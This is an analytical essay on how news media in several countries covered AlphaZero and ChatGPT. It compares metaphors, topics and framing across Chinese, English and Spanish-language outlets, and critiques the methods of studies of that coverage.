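Like "alien", "taught itself" leaves the engineers and their hardware out of the sentence. ChessBase (2017), a chess software company with news sites in several languages, used a Spanish equivalent when it reported DeepMind's claim that the system had learned "en plan autodidacta", as a self-taught person would. One of the experts in Illescas's article, the scientist Diego Rasskin Gutman, rejected the comparison with humans altogether. In his view, AlphaZero did not know how to play chess before its training and still did not after beating Stockfish.

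### Aliens, a Ferrari and the left hand against the right

The most widely repeated metaphor came from the Danish grandmaster Peter Heine Nielsen, who told the BBC that he had always wondered how a superior species would play chess if it landed on Earth, and that now he knew. The World Economic Forum (2017) quoted the remark on its website, in an article about the program's "dizzying ascent to the pinnacle of artificial intelligence". Illescas also quoted it for his readers but called "alien" poetic licence, because people had made AlphaZero.

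Illescas thought AlphaZero's chess was more human than that of any earlier program. It searched selectively, as grandmasters do, and gave up pieces for advantages that would take many moves to appear. In one game it sacrificed a knight early and then manoeuvred quietly, which reminded Illescas of the Soviet champion Mikhail Tal. DeepMind's researchers also called its search "arguably more human-like". Commentators therefore described the same ten published games as both alien and human, and neither description explains much about how the program works.

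In *Google's AlphaZero Destroys Stockfish In 100-Game Match*, Chess.com reporter Mike Klein gave a better image of self-play, comparing it to a robot that receives thousands of metal parts, knows nothing about engines, and tries every combination until it has built a Ferrari. The comparison conveys the trial and error and the absence of instruction, but not how each round of games improves the next. AlphaZero also came nowhere near trying every combination.

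Chinese has an image for self-play, 左右互搏, the left hand fighting the right. It comes from Jin Yong's kung fu novel *The Legend of the Condor Heroes*, in which Zhou Botong, confined alone on an island, trains his two hands to fight each other. The image would present self-play as a human skill familiar to readers of the novels, in contrast to the image of a visiting species. But the Chinese Wikipedia article uses the plain term 自我对弈, "playing against oneself", and nobody appears to have counted how often newspapers preferred the kung fu version. The article does anthropomorphise AlphaGo Zero, attributing its success to "self-reflection" and a creativity of its own.

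Liao's report and the Wikipedia article are poor evidence of how the Chinese press treated AlphaZero, because both are about AlphaGo Zero, the first is an export edition and the second is not journalism. They do give some reason to doubt that Western and Chinese writers used different sets of images. In 2016 the Xinhua reporter Wang had compared AlphaGo to a secret martial arts manual that the next great master would study. In December 2018, when the Science paper came out, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2018) made a very similar comparison for a Western audience in *AlphaZero*, a statement published by DeepMind, likening AlphaZero's games to a great player's secret notebooks.

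### Chess writers and everyone else

Chess writers chose the wildest words. Klein's headline has AlphaZero destroying Stockfish, and he added, "Sorry humans, you had a good run." ChessBase (2017) announced on its English site that the future was here. Nielsen predicted to Klein that this kind of learning would win Nobel Prizes "or even bigger". (DeepMind's Demis Hassabis did share one in 2024, for a different program that predicts the shapes of proteins.)

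The same outlets also questioned the result most closely. Within a week, ChessBase (2017) published professionals' doubts under a headline about comparing orang-utans and apples. Tord Romstad, one of Stockfish's creators, told Chess.com that the result was "not particularly meaningful". Both programs had a fixed one minute per move, so Stockfish could not spend extra time on critical positions, as it was designed to. The version of Stockfish used was a year old and had too little memory for the number of processes it was running. Romstad expected far more draws under normal conditions.

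Illescas added that Stockfish had played without its opening book, the stored library of good first moves. In at least two of the ten published games, Stockfish entered the same line of the Queen's Indian Defence, made a bishop move on move 11 that any such book warns against, and lost. The missing book cannot explain every loss, because Stockfish also lost a game from the same position after playing the recommended pawn move.

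DeepMind's second match largely proved Romstad right about the draws. Silver and Hubert reported that AlphaZero won 155 of the 1,000 games and lost 6, so 84 percent were draws, up from 72 percent in the first match. AlphaZero was still clearly stronger, but "destroys" fits that score less well. According to the website chess24, the remaining doubt was about hardware, because AlphaZero ran on four of Google's specialised chips and Stockfish on 44 ordinary processors.

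In December 2017, general reporters repeated the chess world's amazement at AlphaZero but few of its complaints about the match. The Guardian's reporter noted that the paper had not been peer-reviewed, quoted Garry Kasparov's praise from Chess.com and did not mention the time limit or the opening book. The article's one sceptic, the computer scientist Joanna Bryson, said that chess was "still a discrete task", which is a caution about AI in general, whereas the chess writers were asking whether the match had been fair. An exception is Crowder (2018), *Artificial intelligence eats chess computers for lunch*, in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. Crowder, a self-described mediocre tournament player, called AlphaZero a "digital doohickey" and pointed out that 44 million games was a lot more practice than people get.

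A year later the mathematician Steven Strogatz wrote about AlphaZero for the New York Times, under a line announcing a new age of insight that "for humans, may not last long". The worry was that machines would understand things that people could no longer follow. The chess blog Goddesschess reposted the article in *Latest Developments in Chess-Playing Algorithms in Artificial Intelligence* (2018), added "Scares the Crap Out of Me!" to the title and mentioned the Terminator.

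Leontxo García, the chess correspondent of the Spanish daily El País, took almost the opposite view. In *El chip que inspira al genio* ("The chip that inspires the genius"), García (2020) wrote that humans, who used to teach machines chess, were now learning from them. He cited the world champion, Magnus Carlsen, whose style had become much more attractive under AlphaZero's influence and who had just gone 115 games without a loss. By 2020, García could see what players had done with the new ideas. It is hard to tell how much of his optimism came from this hindsight and how much from his knowledge of chess.

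| Source | Headline | Verb | Metaphor | Risk or promise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Guardian, 2017 | *AlphaZero AI beats champion chess program after teaching itself in four hours* | beats | self-taught pupil | many uses, but "still a discrete task" |
| Klein, Chess.com | "Google's AlphaZero Destroys Stockfish In 100-Game Match" | destroys | robot building a Ferrari | Nobel Prizes |
| Strogatz, on Goddesschess, 2018 | "One Giant Step for a Chess-Playing Machine" | takes a step | moon landing | insight that humans may lose |
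| Illescas, translated from Spanish | "AlphaZero, Machines or Gods?" | defeats | god; alien, with reservations | unpredictable consequences for humanity |
| Telos, Spain | "AlphaZero vapulea a Stockfish" ("AlphaZero thrashes Stockfish") | thrashes | journey through chess history | more than one machine beating another |
| García, El País, 2020 | "El chip que inspira al genio" ("The chip that inspires the genius") | inspires | teacher | better human chess |
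| La Nación, Argentina, later retrospective | "La inteligencia artificial y el ajedrez" ("Artificial intelligence and chess") | learns | quick pupil | help for grandmasters |
| Liao, Yicai Global, 2017, on AlphaGo Zero | "AlphaGo Zero Beats Its Forerunner" | beats | learner from scratch | discoveries that took people millennia |

### From "Eastern chess" to chess

In 2016, Spanish-language editors had to explain Go before they could explain AlphaGo. Chile's The Clinic reported Lee's second defeat, with copy from the Spanish news agency EFE, under the headline *Máquina de Google vence a campeón mundial de go* ("Google machine beats world Go champion"), and the headline added that Go was "known as Eastern chess". In *Artificial intelligence. The latest AI can work things out without being taught*, a digest of an Economist article, Mexico's national university (UNAM) still described Go as the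 East's counterpart to chess and got Lee's score wrong.

Chess needed no such introduction, but readers already knew that a computer had beaten the world champion in 1997. The Guardian, Scientific American and La Nación all mentioned Deep Blue's win over Kasparov, and Scientific American described it as the start of an era of "machines overtaking humanity". Another computer victory at chess would not have made much of a headline, which probably helps to explain why reporters concentrated on AlphaZero's four hours of training.

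The 2016 story also had a human loser. La Voz, an Argentine paper, later told it as the tragedy of Lee Sedol, a national hero who accepted a challenge from a London company and gave up the game three years afterwards. Nobody in the AlphaZero story lost anything comparable, which may have made writers more comfortable with violent language. EFE wrote that the machine "defeated" Lee, whereas Telos wrote that AlphaZero thrashed Stockfish and smashed it to pieces. The type of outlet explains this difference at least as well, since EFE is a news agency and agencies prefer plain verbs. The Guardian also used plain verbs for AlphaZero. La Nación, looking back, wrote that Deep Blue had "crushed" Kasparov, so writers did not reserve violent verbs for matches between machines.

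A firmer difference is that Spanish-language journalists could find experts at home. The Clinic had depended on an agency report from a hotel in Seoul, but for AlphaZero, Spain had García at El País, the grandmaster Paco Vallejo, and Illescas. Vallejo's tweet about one of the games became famous among players, and Illescas could replay the moves and tell readers where Stockfish had gone wrong.

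## ChatGPT in Chinese and global English-language news

The public could only watch AlphaGo and AlphaZero, but readers could try ChatGPT themselves after OpenAI released it on 30 November 2022. OpenAI did not offer it in mainland China, yet by mid-January 2023 China led the world in Google searches for "ChatGPT". India TV's *ChatGPT demand on Google hits a record high, China takes top interest* (2023) added that Tencent, the owner of the messaging app WeChat, had removed ChatGPT-related programs from its platform. Nepali Telecom listed the search scores for 13 January as China 100, Nepal 35, Norway 28, Singapore 27 and Israel 26.

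The ranking is less impressive than it looks. AI Impacts' *How popular is ChatGPT?* explains that Google's search scores are percentages of a peak, not numbers of searches, and that Google ranks countries by the share of their searches that contain the term. China blocks Google, so the few people who use it from the mainland need software to get around the block, and they are probably more interested in foreign technology than most. A score of 100 means that ChatGPT made up an unusually large share of this small group's searches.

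Some people still found ways to use ChatGPT. *Where real intelligence defeats AI* (Zhang, 2023), a China Daily comment of 8 February, described a WeChat group whose members could talk to a robot account built on the technology. When Zhang asked it how to have two girlfriends, it replied, "Are you crazy?" Interest in China later fell, according to selfboot.cn (2023), a personal blog, which noted that Google searches from the country peaked in February and had dropped to about a fifth of that level by October, while searches worldwide stayed high.

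### Four collections of texts

Chen, Chen and Lu (2025), in *Buzz Across Borders*, asked how a product with so few Chinese users received so much coverage in Chinese news. They collected texts containing the word "ChatGPT" published from 30 November 2022 to 30 November 2023. On Weibo, a Chinese platform similar to Twitter, they found 30,061 posts by media accounts and 226,374 by other accounts. They also collected 71,457 articles from a list of about 1,500 English-language outlets around the world, and 807,508 Facebook posts as a proxy for global social media.

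English-language outlets began covering ChatGPT soon after its release, whereas Chinese media accounts hardly mentioned it until late January 2023. Coverage in both peaked in February. English-language coverage then stayed high, with several more peaks, while Chinese coverage fell to a low level within about four months. This drop may overstate how quickly Chinese journalists lost interest. By summer they had Chinese chatbots to write about, and the count would miss posts about those chatbots that didn't mention ChatGPT.

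The comparison is also between short social media posts and full articles, and a post often has room for only one point. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that treating all English-language media as one group hides differences between countries, and that Facebook's users are disproportionately Western.

### What the stories were about

To compare subjects, the team ran a seeded topic model separately on the Chinese and English texts. In such a model, researchers supply a few typical words per topic, and the software assigns each text to a topic. Cleaning the texts reduced the collections to 22,635 Chinese posts and 58,360 English-language articles.

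| Topic | Chinese news | Global English-language news |
|---|---|---|
| Regulation | 10.0% | 11.4% |
| Concerns (ethical and legal) | 12.9% | 14.9% |
| Finance | 11.1% | 13.8% |
| Chinese technology firms | 18.5% | 14.9% |
| American technology firms | 17.4% | 14.6% |
| Education | 10.9% | 16.2% |
| Other | 19.1% | 14.1% |

Chen and colleagues grant that the percentages look similar at a glance, but they stress that the differences on all six named topics are statistically significant (p < 0.001). With 81,000 texts, almost any difference would be. A common measure of effect size, Cohen's h, compares two proportions p₁ and p₂ in a way that does not depend on the number of texts:

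h = 2 arcsin √p₁ − 2 arcsin √p₂

The effect size is 0.06 for the gap in concerns and 0.16 for the gap in education, both below the conventional threshold of 0.2 for a small effect. With 500 texts from each side, chance alone would produce a gap as large as the one in concerns more than one time in three, but a gap as large as the one in education only about once in 70 times. The education gap is therefore probably real, though modest, at about one text in nine on one side and one in six on the other.

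The model itself is a bigger worry. Its output implies that English-language outlets published more articles about Chinese technology firms (8,730) than about American ones (8,515), which is very hard to believe in a year when Microsoft and Google were both launching chatbots. The model may have spread many of the English articles roughly evenly across its seven categories, since an even split would give each 14.3 percent and the global shares all lie between 11.4 and 16.2 percent. The cleaning could be part of the cause, because the team deleted every word that appeared in more than 10 percent of the texts. These may well have included "Microsoft" and "Google", the words that best identify a story about American firms.

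Excluding the large "other" category on the Chinese side shrinks the gap in concerns from 2.0 to 1.4 points and widens the gap in stories about Chinese firms from 3.5 to 5.4. The evidence that Chinese outlets worried less about ChatGPT is therefore thin, but there is better evidence that they paid more attention to Chinese companies and less to schools, if the labels mean what they seem to.

Chen and colleagues suggest that Chinese outlets wrote less about education because few of their readers could use ChatGPT. This is plausible, since teachers have less reason to fear cheating with a tool their pupils can't use. But Chinese educators did write about ChatGPT. Hunan University of Technology and Business' *High Education News* (2023) devoted a whole issue to reprinted articles about it. Questions in the titles included whether ChatGPT was Aladdin's lamp or Pandora's box, a friend or an enemy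 of schools, and a marvel or a "grey rhino" (a large, obvious danger that people ignore).

Columbia Journalism Review collected several alarming English-language headlines, including one that called ChatGPT "the scarily intelligent robot who can do your job better than you". *A computational mapping of global digital discourse on ChatGPT*, which covered 141,509 articles in more than 100 languages, also found a more positive tone in South and East Asia and more scepticism about regulation in Western coverage. That finding is about tone across whole regions, so it isn't evidence that the two-point gap in concerns is meaningful.

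### What predicted Chinese news

Chen and colleagues then used a Granger test on daily changes to examine whether the other three collections influenced the volume of Chinese news. One series "Granger-causes" another if its past values, such as the number of Facebook posts over the previous five days, improve a forecast of the second series beyond what that series' own past allows. This means the first series helps predict the second, but it doesn't show that the first causes the second.

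Posts by ordinary Weibo users strongly predicted Chinese news (F = 13.7, p < 0.001). Facebook posts predicted it more weakly (F = 2.9, p = 0.013), and global English-language news was only a borderline significant predictor (F = 2.2, p = 0.050). The team counts all three relationships as confirmed and sees the last as support for the theory that news flows from core countries such as the United States to China, but a p-value of 0.050 is weak support for such a broad theory.

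Even the strong result may not mean that Weibo users influenced the news. Both could be responding to the same event, such as a Microsoft announcement, with users reacting within minutes and media accounts posting for days. The published table also tests only whether Weibo users predicted the news, not the reverse.

China already topped the search ranking on 13 January, about two weeks before interest rose among its media accounts. This also fits the idea that the public moved first, whereas agenda-setting theory would predict the opposite order.

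### Two weeks in early 2023

Coverage in China surged from 27 January to 9 February 2023. Chen and colleagues identified this period with burst-detection software and by looking at the graph. It began on the last day of the Lunar New Year holiday, so part of the jump may be journalists returning to work. Media accounts published 2,259 posts in those two weeks, 7.5 percent of the year's total. Findings about these posts therefore describe the start of the wave, not most of the year's coverage.

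The most active account belonged to Cailian Press, a financial news service, with 80 posts, followed by Sina Tech with 64. The top ten also included IT Home (43) and Forbes China (40), but no party newspaper or central state outlet. Chen and colleagues conclude that market-driven media, the outlets that depend on advertisers and subscribers, fuelled the hype. This is true of the busiest accounts, but the top ten published at most about 27 percent of the posts, since only Cailian Press posted more than 64 times, and post counts don't measure how many people read each post.

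These outlets copied one another heavily. Weibo hashtags often read like short headlines, so a shared hashtag suggests a shared story. One announcing Microsoft's integration of ChatGPT into its search engine, Bing, appeared 86 times. The team also used GPT-4o to extract names from the posts, and the same ones recurred: OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, then Baidu and Alibaba, along with Elon Musk, Bill Gates and Baidu's chief executive, Robin Li. Three of the ten most reposted posts about Baidu's chatbot were nearly identical and carried the same video, though each came from a different outlet.

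The idea of a Chinese ChatGPT entered the coverage with Baidu's chatbot, ERNIE Bot. Baidu confirmed on 7 February that it was building the chatbot, and Sina Tech's post about it that day drew 6,602 reposts. Chen and colleagues see strong nationalist sentiment in such posts, which presented Baidu as a challenger to OpenAI and Google. But they studied the most popular posts about ERNIE Bot, which were bound to be about a Chinese rival, so their findings can't show how common the national theme was in the coverage as a whole. The Sina Tech post also reported that Baidu's shares had risen by almost 6 percent, so its readers may have been drawn by financial interest as much as by patriotism.

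Local newspapers covered ChatGPT similarly. On 14 February, the Zhengzhou Evening News (2023) wrote that ChatGPT was setting off a new round of competition in AI, and listed Microsoft, Google, Baidu, Alibaba and the online retailer JD as competitors. The competition here is between companies, but this framing could easily turn into a race between China and the United States. Scientists in the article expected a decade-long battle over who would supply the basic software on which other firms build. They also warned that ChatGPT sometimes "talks nonsense with a straight face", and one said it could not be the author of a scientific paper because an author has to take responsibility for the work.

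Nanhai Today (2023), another local paper, compared ChatGPT with AlphaGo on the last day of the burst. AlphaGo had beaten Ke Jie, it wrote, but only at Go, whereas ChatGPT had entered everyday work and life. The authorities had kept the Ke Jie match off Chinese screens in 2017, but the paper expected its readers to remember it as a milestone, ahead of AlphaGo's match against Lee Sedol. Most of the article was about uses for ChatGPT, including as a "financial manager" that could explain Warren Buffett's investment strategy, and its list of industries that would benefit came from a stockbroker's report.

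### State media and commercial media

No state outlets were in the top ten, but state media did cover ChatGPT. Huanqiu (2023), the Chinese-language site of the nationalist Global Times, published a long article that February about investors, how such tools might go from losing money to making it, and Bill Gates, who was excited about AI but thought it could go wrong. The article did not focus on competition with America, as might have been expected. Tang's *AI Chatbot* (2023), published on the English page of Science and Technology Daily, conveyed the excitement by quoting the American magazines Bloomberg and Fortune, and put the risks in its headline.

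China Daily published two different assessments of ChatGPT within a week. On 9 February, an expert in *Is ChatGPT a high-tech breakthrough?* (2023) called the chatbot "high-tech progress, not a revolution". On 15 February, *Will ChatGPT replace humans?* (2023) said it was changing the world and had started a new global AI race. The two texts probably differ because the first is an academic's opinion and the second advertises a video.

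Emma Lupano's chapter in *Artificial Intelligence and Human Perception* (2025) is the most detailed analysis of AI commentary in People's Daily, the Communist Party's main newspaper. It compares 26 of the newspaper's commentaries on AI with 47 from the commercial magazine Caixin Weekly, all from the year after ChatGPT's release. Lupano looked for five frames that researchers often use to study news: conflict, human impact, responsibility, morality and economic consequences.

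Lupano found no conflict frame in People's Daily. Its most common frame was responsibility, which it nearly always assigned to a government that had the situation under control. One commentary called the robotics industry a window onto the "big chess game" of China's industrial development, a metaphor that Lupano argues presents the leadership as a strategist who thinks many moves ahead. Other commentaries inspired wonder with accounts of a robot that peeled a quail's egg without tearing the membrane and a "machine chemist" that found more than 20 good combinations of materials in just over ten days. The only commentary to raise a moral question insisted that AI must not pose as a doctor, and praised Beijing's health authorities for having already drawn up rules.

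Caixin's commentators wrote mostly about the economy and people, but they also used the conflict frame. Lupano (2025) translates several passages in *Between the Lines*. In one, the writer predicted that ChatGPT would destroy jobs faster and on a larger scale than the automation of physical work had. In another, the writer imagined Hitler assembling a team to develop AI in his Berlin bunker, in which case humanity could "kiss the world goodbye". Some commentaries portrayed the Party as solving these problems, but others left it out, as though the technology might be beyond its control. Caixin's writers also argued that private companies were indispensable to Chinese innovation, a pointed claim after several years of official pressure on the technology industry.

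This is one scholar's interpretation of 73 articles, and People's Daily's optimism has an obvious source in government policy. Lupano quotes the Chinese government's 2017 AI plan, which was published within two months of Ke Jie's defeat in Wuzhen and instructs traditional and new media to publicise AI progress promptly and guide public opinion. The instruction supports the suspicion that policy explains much of the calm in Chinese coverage of AlphaGo, at least in party newspapers.

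Other research appears to contradict Lupano. Chen and colleagues cite a finding that state-owned outlets stressed ChatGPT's errors and ethical problems, while private ones emphasised novelty and business opportunities. Both may be right. State outlets could freely criticise ChatGPT, an American product that China blocked in March 2023, but the People's Daily commentaries were about AI in general, which was a national project. "Commercial" or "market-driven" media is also too broad a category, because it includes both Caixin, which sells analysis to paying readers, and Sina Tech and Cailian Press, which depend on publishing quickly.

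Social media did not necessarily offer a more critical view. In 2022 Jing Zeng, Chung-hong Chan and Mike Schäfer published a comparison of 140,000 articles about AI that appeared on People's Daily Online and WeChat from 2015 to 2018. They had expected WeChat writers to challenge the official view, but found that the two platforms largely agreed about AI's economic benefits and that critical debate was rare, as Lupano and Orrù's volume also notes. Companies and government agencies dominated the discussion on both. However, many WeChat articles come from organisations' public accounts, so the study compared official news with semi-professional publishing more than with private opinion.

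Later work found more dissent among ordinary users. Zhang (2025), in *Affective counterpublics under constraint*, analysed 20,037 Weibo posts about AI ethics from August 2023 to January 2025. Institutional accounts promoted compliance with the rules, while ordinary users expressed a range of emotional responses, most prominently satire. *The AI revolution and techno-nationalism* (2024), a study of state media portrayals of ChatGPT and the public response, found both admiration for the West and hostility to it. Journalists have been critical too, mostly about technology in China. According to Sixth Tone's *How Does Chinese Media Write About AI?*, Chinese outlets have published dozens of investigations into how AI affects people's lives and work.

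### Taiwan

The Communist Party does not control Taiwan's Chinese-language press, and Taiwanese readers could use ChatGPT. If censorship or lack of access were the main reason mainland outlets concentrated on domestic companies, we would expect Taiwanese coverage of ChatGPT to be quite different.

For a master's thesis at National Chengchi University, *When ChatGPT Took Center Stage*, Kung (2026) coded 988 articles on generative AI from four Taiwanese outlets: ETtoday, Liberty Times Net, United Daily News and Economic Daily News. Kung found that the coverage combined optimism about technology with national feeling. Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced chips, so journalists repeatedly connected generative AI with the island's competitiveness, industrial strengths and national development. Kung cites a Liberty Times headline quoting an executive of the chip designer Arm, who called Taiwan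 the centre of the AI industry.

So a free press can also cover an American chatbot as a story about national industry. A country's economic stake in AI seems to be enough to produce that frame, which also fits the South Korean headlines about Samsung. The comparison is loose, because Kung's categories differ from those of Chen's team, and one of Kung's four outlets is a business daily. It also doesn't establish why Chinese journalists were calm about AlphaGo.

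Access to ChatGPT could still explain the gap in education coverage. Researchers could test this by coding Taiwanese and mainland Chinese news with the same rules and checking whether Taiwanese journalists, whose readers could use the chatbot, wrote more about schools.

Taiwanese outlets also covered a risk that mainland outlets had no reason to print. Another Liberty Times article that Kung cites, from April 2025, reported that Taiwan's National Security Bureau had accused China of using AI to step up its "cognitive warfare" against the island, with 510,000 disputed messages in three months.

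## ChatGPT in European and Latin American newspapers

Like readers in Taiwan, most readers in Europe and Latin America could use ChatGPT. But few countries in either region had a large AI or chip industry, so their journalists had less reason to write about national competition. A comparison of Spanish- and English-language newspapers supports this, though some of the difference probably comes from the researchers' choice of newspapers.

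### Spanish against English

*Reframing Datafication* (Paganoni and Becerra, 2026) compares 826 Spanish-language articles from nine outlets in Argentina, Chile, Mexico and Spain with 836 English-language articles from twelve outlets in Australia, Britain, Canada and the United States. They searched for "big data" and "artificial intelligence" in articles published up to July 2024 and took no more than 100 articles from any outlet. They ran a 20-topic model on the articles in each language, read the most typical articles for each topic, and grouped the topics into six narratives.

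Articles that set AI against humans took up about the same space in both languages. English-language outlets wrote far more about companies and investors, surveillance by police and technology firms, and competition between the United States and China. They also wrote more about data centres' electricity and water use. Spanish-language outlets wrote more about European regulation, schools, jobs and image generators. In one Mexican story, people were outraged that someone had put an AI filter on the Virgin of Guadalupe.

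Journalists in both languages compared AI with the human mind. El País, Spain's leading centre-left daily, asked whether an artificial device could ever match the human brain, and The New York Times asked whether a computer could devise a theory of everything. Journalists had usually described big data as a "flood", a "deluge" or "the new oil". For AI, they switched to words for people, such as "clever" and "sentient", and called a chatbot's errors "hallucinations". Paganoni and Becerra object that this makes AI look like an independent force and hides the companies behind it. The same objection applies to saying that AlphaZero "taught itself".

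The war metaphors they quote, including "chatbot wars", "warring tech giants", "arms race" and "Cold War 2.0", come from narratives that were mainly or only in English. War language also appeared in Spanish-language journalism. In *ChatGPT*, a study of five newspapers in Spain, González-Arias and López-García (2023) found that "a war for AI dominance has begun" was among the most common opinions about the technology industry. These newspapers described a war between companies, chiefly Google and Microsoft, as the Zhengzhou Evening News did.

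The choice of outlets probably explains much of the gap in business coverage. The English list includes two business dailies, The Wall Street Journal and The Australian Financial Review, which could account for up to 200 of the 836 articles. All nine Spanish-language outlets are general newspapers or news sites. The same problem weakened the comparison of South Korean and American headlines.

Paganoni collected most of the English articles from a news archive, going back to October 2019, while Becerra used the search engines on the Spanish-language outlets' own sites, which favoured recent stories about AI and ChatGPT. The English sample therefore probably contains more articles from the years when big data and privacy scandals dominated technology news, which would inflate its share of surveillance stories. The English articles were also nearly twice as long, at about 1,580 words against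 875, so they had room for more themes.

Some surveillance stories in Spanish may have ended up under another topic. The Chilean daily La Tercera reported that the government was presenting an AI video surveillance programme for 14 municipalities. Paganoni and Becerra cite the story as an example of AI in government, in a group of mostly optimistic articles. Britain's Daily Mail described similar police technology as "Orwellian", and they count that story as surveillance. Comparing only the size of the surveillance topic would miss this difference in framing.

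The gap in regulation stories is easier to believe because Spain is in the European Union, which was writing the world's first comprehensive AI law. *Multifocal analysis of narratives and representations of the European AI Act* suggests, though, that Spanish digital media covered the law more for politicians and experts than for ordinary users. Latin American outlets also reported on foreign rules. Paganoni and Becerra cite a study of the Argentine press in which such stories left the impression that developed countries make the decisions about innovation. That impression may weaken demand for rules at home.

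As for jobs, they suggest that labour markets in Mexico and Argentina differ from those in the United States and Britain. That is plausible, but both of the Spanish-language job headlines they quote are from newspapers in Spain. One, in El País, reported the International Monetary Fund's warning that AI would affect 60 percent of jobs in advanced economies.

### Spain's first hundred days

González-Arias and López-García's study of Spain covers 176 articles published in the 100 days after ChatGPT's release. The articles came from El País, the centre-right El Mundo, the left-wing sites elDiario.es and infoLibre, and La Voz de Galicia, a regional paper in the north-west. The researchers identified statements of opinion and recorded the subject and speaker of each. They used 106 statements from each outlet because infoLibre had only that many.

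| Subject | Share of 530 statements |
|---|---|
| Need for regulation and control | 22.9% |
| ChatGPT's limitations | 21.7% |
| ChatGPT's capabilities | 18.6% |
| Effects on the technology industry | 10.8% |
| ChatGPT as an innovation | 10.2% |
| Education | 6.9% |
| Work | 6.0% |
| Journalism | 2.7% |

Schools and jobs rank near the bottom, although Paganoni and Becerra found them more prominent in Spanish than in English. The findings are compatible because one study compares two languages and the other ranks subjects within one country. The studies also count different things, since one counts statements of opinion and the other counts articles, and an article about cheating pupils may contain few opinions.

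Journalists and guest writers expressed 38 percent of the opinions, researchers another 38 percent and technology companies 12 percent. Although regulation was the leading subject, Spanish politicians made only 0.8 percent of the statements, or about four. The journalists and guest writers were the sceptics, and their most common opinions were that ChatGPT made significant mistakes and that the technology was immature.

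The newspapers also differed a lot. Regulation accounted for 33 percent of El Mundo's statements and 14 percent of La Voz de Galicia's. El País gave the most space to ChatGPT's capabilities (25 percent) and to work (11.5 percent). These figures are rough because the researchers kept only the first 106 statements from each newspaper, so the results for newspapers with many more depend on which articles came first in the file.

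Some commentators also thought that Spain could become a centre for AI technology. This was a minor theme, but it resembles the hopes that Taiwanese and South Korean journalists had for their own industries.

### Did the news become more alarmed?

The best evidence for English-language news comes from Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024), in *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*. They collected 5,846 articles mentioning AI from 18 of the most visited free news sites (eight American, five British and five Indian), published in the six months before ChatGPT's launch and the six months after. The monthly average rose from 132 articles to 842. The Indian sites had published very little about AI before the launch, and their coverage of it grew about tenfold.

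The team used software to label the kinds of situation that the words in each sentence evoke. "Warn", for example, evokes a speaker, a message and a topic. Linguists call these situations semantic frames, which are much narrower than news frames. The share of articles with at least one danger-related label rose from 37.7 percent before the launch to 44.8 percent after it. But the later articles also mentioned AI more often, which gave each one more chances to pick up such a label. A fairer measure is the share of danger labels among all labels, which rose from 1.76 to 2.19 percent.

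That increase is modest, and the growth in coverage mattered more to readers. Multiplying the shares by the number of articles gives about 300 articles with a danger label before the launch and about 2,260 after it. The change would have seemed small to someone who read only AI news, but a person reading the news at random would have come across AI and danger together more than seven times as often.

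The labels don't distinguish between AI as the danger and AI as the remedy, so two of the researchers read 200 danger-related sentences from each period. One judged that AI was the source of the danger in 35 percent of the earlier sentences and 64 percent of the later ones. The other's figures were 31 and 67.5 percent. Many of the new dangers were specific, such as fraudulent emails and cheating in exams. But vague references to the risks of AI also roughly doubled, from 13 to 28 percent in one researcher's count and from 16 to 30.5 percent in the other's.

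By contrast, the share of anthropomorphic sentences, those that gave AI a mental or verbal role, fell from 3.2 to 2.3 percent after the launch. More than a fifth of those published before the launch came from a stock celebrity story about what AI "thinks" a famous person will look like at 70. After the launch, reporters wrote more often that AI "said" something.

Sanguinetti and Palomo (2024), in *An Alien in the Newsroom*, studied almost exactly the same twelve months in five countries and four languages. They took one national and one regional newspaper from each country:

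- Britain: The Guardian and Manchester Evening News
- France: Le Monde and Ouest France
- Germany: Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung and Münchner Merkur
- Spain: El País and La Voz de Galicia
- United States: The New York Times and San Francisco Chronicle

One study found 273 AI headlines in the six months before ChatGPT's release and 1,409 in the six months after. Positive headlines outnumbered negative ones in both periods, but the positive share fell by 26 percent and the negative share rose by 59 percent.

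### An index of anxiety

Sanguinetti and Palomo wanted to measure "AI anxiety", the unease that comes from presenting AI as autonomous, opaque and independent of people. They thought this was a better approach than categorizing coverage as positive or negative. Their model example is the historian Yuval Noah Harari's remark that "we have just encountered an alien intelligence".

They listed textual features that earlier researchers had connected with this unease or with clickbait, then used software to check every headline for them. The features included AI as the grammatical agent, verbs normally used for people applied to AI, question marks, pronouns, the future tense, expressions of uncertainty, readability, and the number of people, places and organisations named. They also used OpenAI's GPT-4o to assess whether each headline presented AI as dehumanising, uncontrollable, dangerous or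 likely to replace people.

After dropping five features, the team had nine. They standardised each one, which means expressing it as a distance from the average headline, and fed them into a principal component analysis. This method looks for weighted sums of the features that capture as much as possible of the variation between headlines. The team kept three such sums and added them up:

index = S₁ + S₂ + S₃, where Sₖ = wₖ₁z₁ + wₖ₂z₂ + … + wₖ₉z₉

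Here z₁ to z₉ are the standardised features and the w's are the weights the researchers chose. Finally, they rescaled the index to run from 0 to 10.

Sanguinetti and Palomo report a McDonald's omega of 0.587 for the nine features. Omega measures how well a set of items reflects one underlying thing, with a maximum of 1, and researchers usually want at least 0.7. The team reached 0.587 only after dropping the five other features. One of the remaining nine counts a headline as more anxious if it names few people or places, but such headlines tended to score low on the other features.

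The index seems to measure a style of headline at least as much as a feeling. For example, the invented headline "Could AI help you sleep better?" isn't alarming, but it would score high on most of the features because it has a question mark, a pronoun, an expression of uncertainty, short words, AI as the agent and no names.

That makes comparisons between countries risky. Manchester Evening News, The Guardian and The New York Times had the highest scores, which Sanguinetti and Palomo read as a sign of more sensational coverage in English. But English-language websites may simply use more questions and address the reader more often. Comparing the same newspaper's coverage before and after ChatGPT is safer.

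On that comparison, the index fell by 6.8 percent in the national papers and rose by 61.4 percent in the regional ones. El País was the only national paper where it rose, by 12.9 percent. Sanguinetti and Palomo suggest that regional newsrooms with little experience of AI rushed into the subject and covered it less soberly.

The regional figure rests on very few headlines. Working backwards from the published growth rates, we get the following numbers.

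| Regional newspaper | Headlines before ChatGPT | Headlines after | Change in index |
|---|---|---|---|
| La Voz de Galicia | 79 | 156 | +59% |
| San Francisco Chronicle | 10 | 107 | +50% |
| Münchner Merkur | 5 | 188 | +19% |
| Manchester Evening News | 1 | 27 | +16% |
| Ouest France | 7 | 4 | a rise |

The change at Manchester Evening News compares 27 headlines with one. La Voz de Galicia had the lowest anxiety score of all ten papers, and its share of the regional headlines fell from 77 to 32 percent. That drop would have raised the regional average even if no paper had changed its style. The group's 61 percent rise is also larger than the rise at any of the four papers that supplied nearly all the headlines, so the changing mix of papers probably accounts for part of it.

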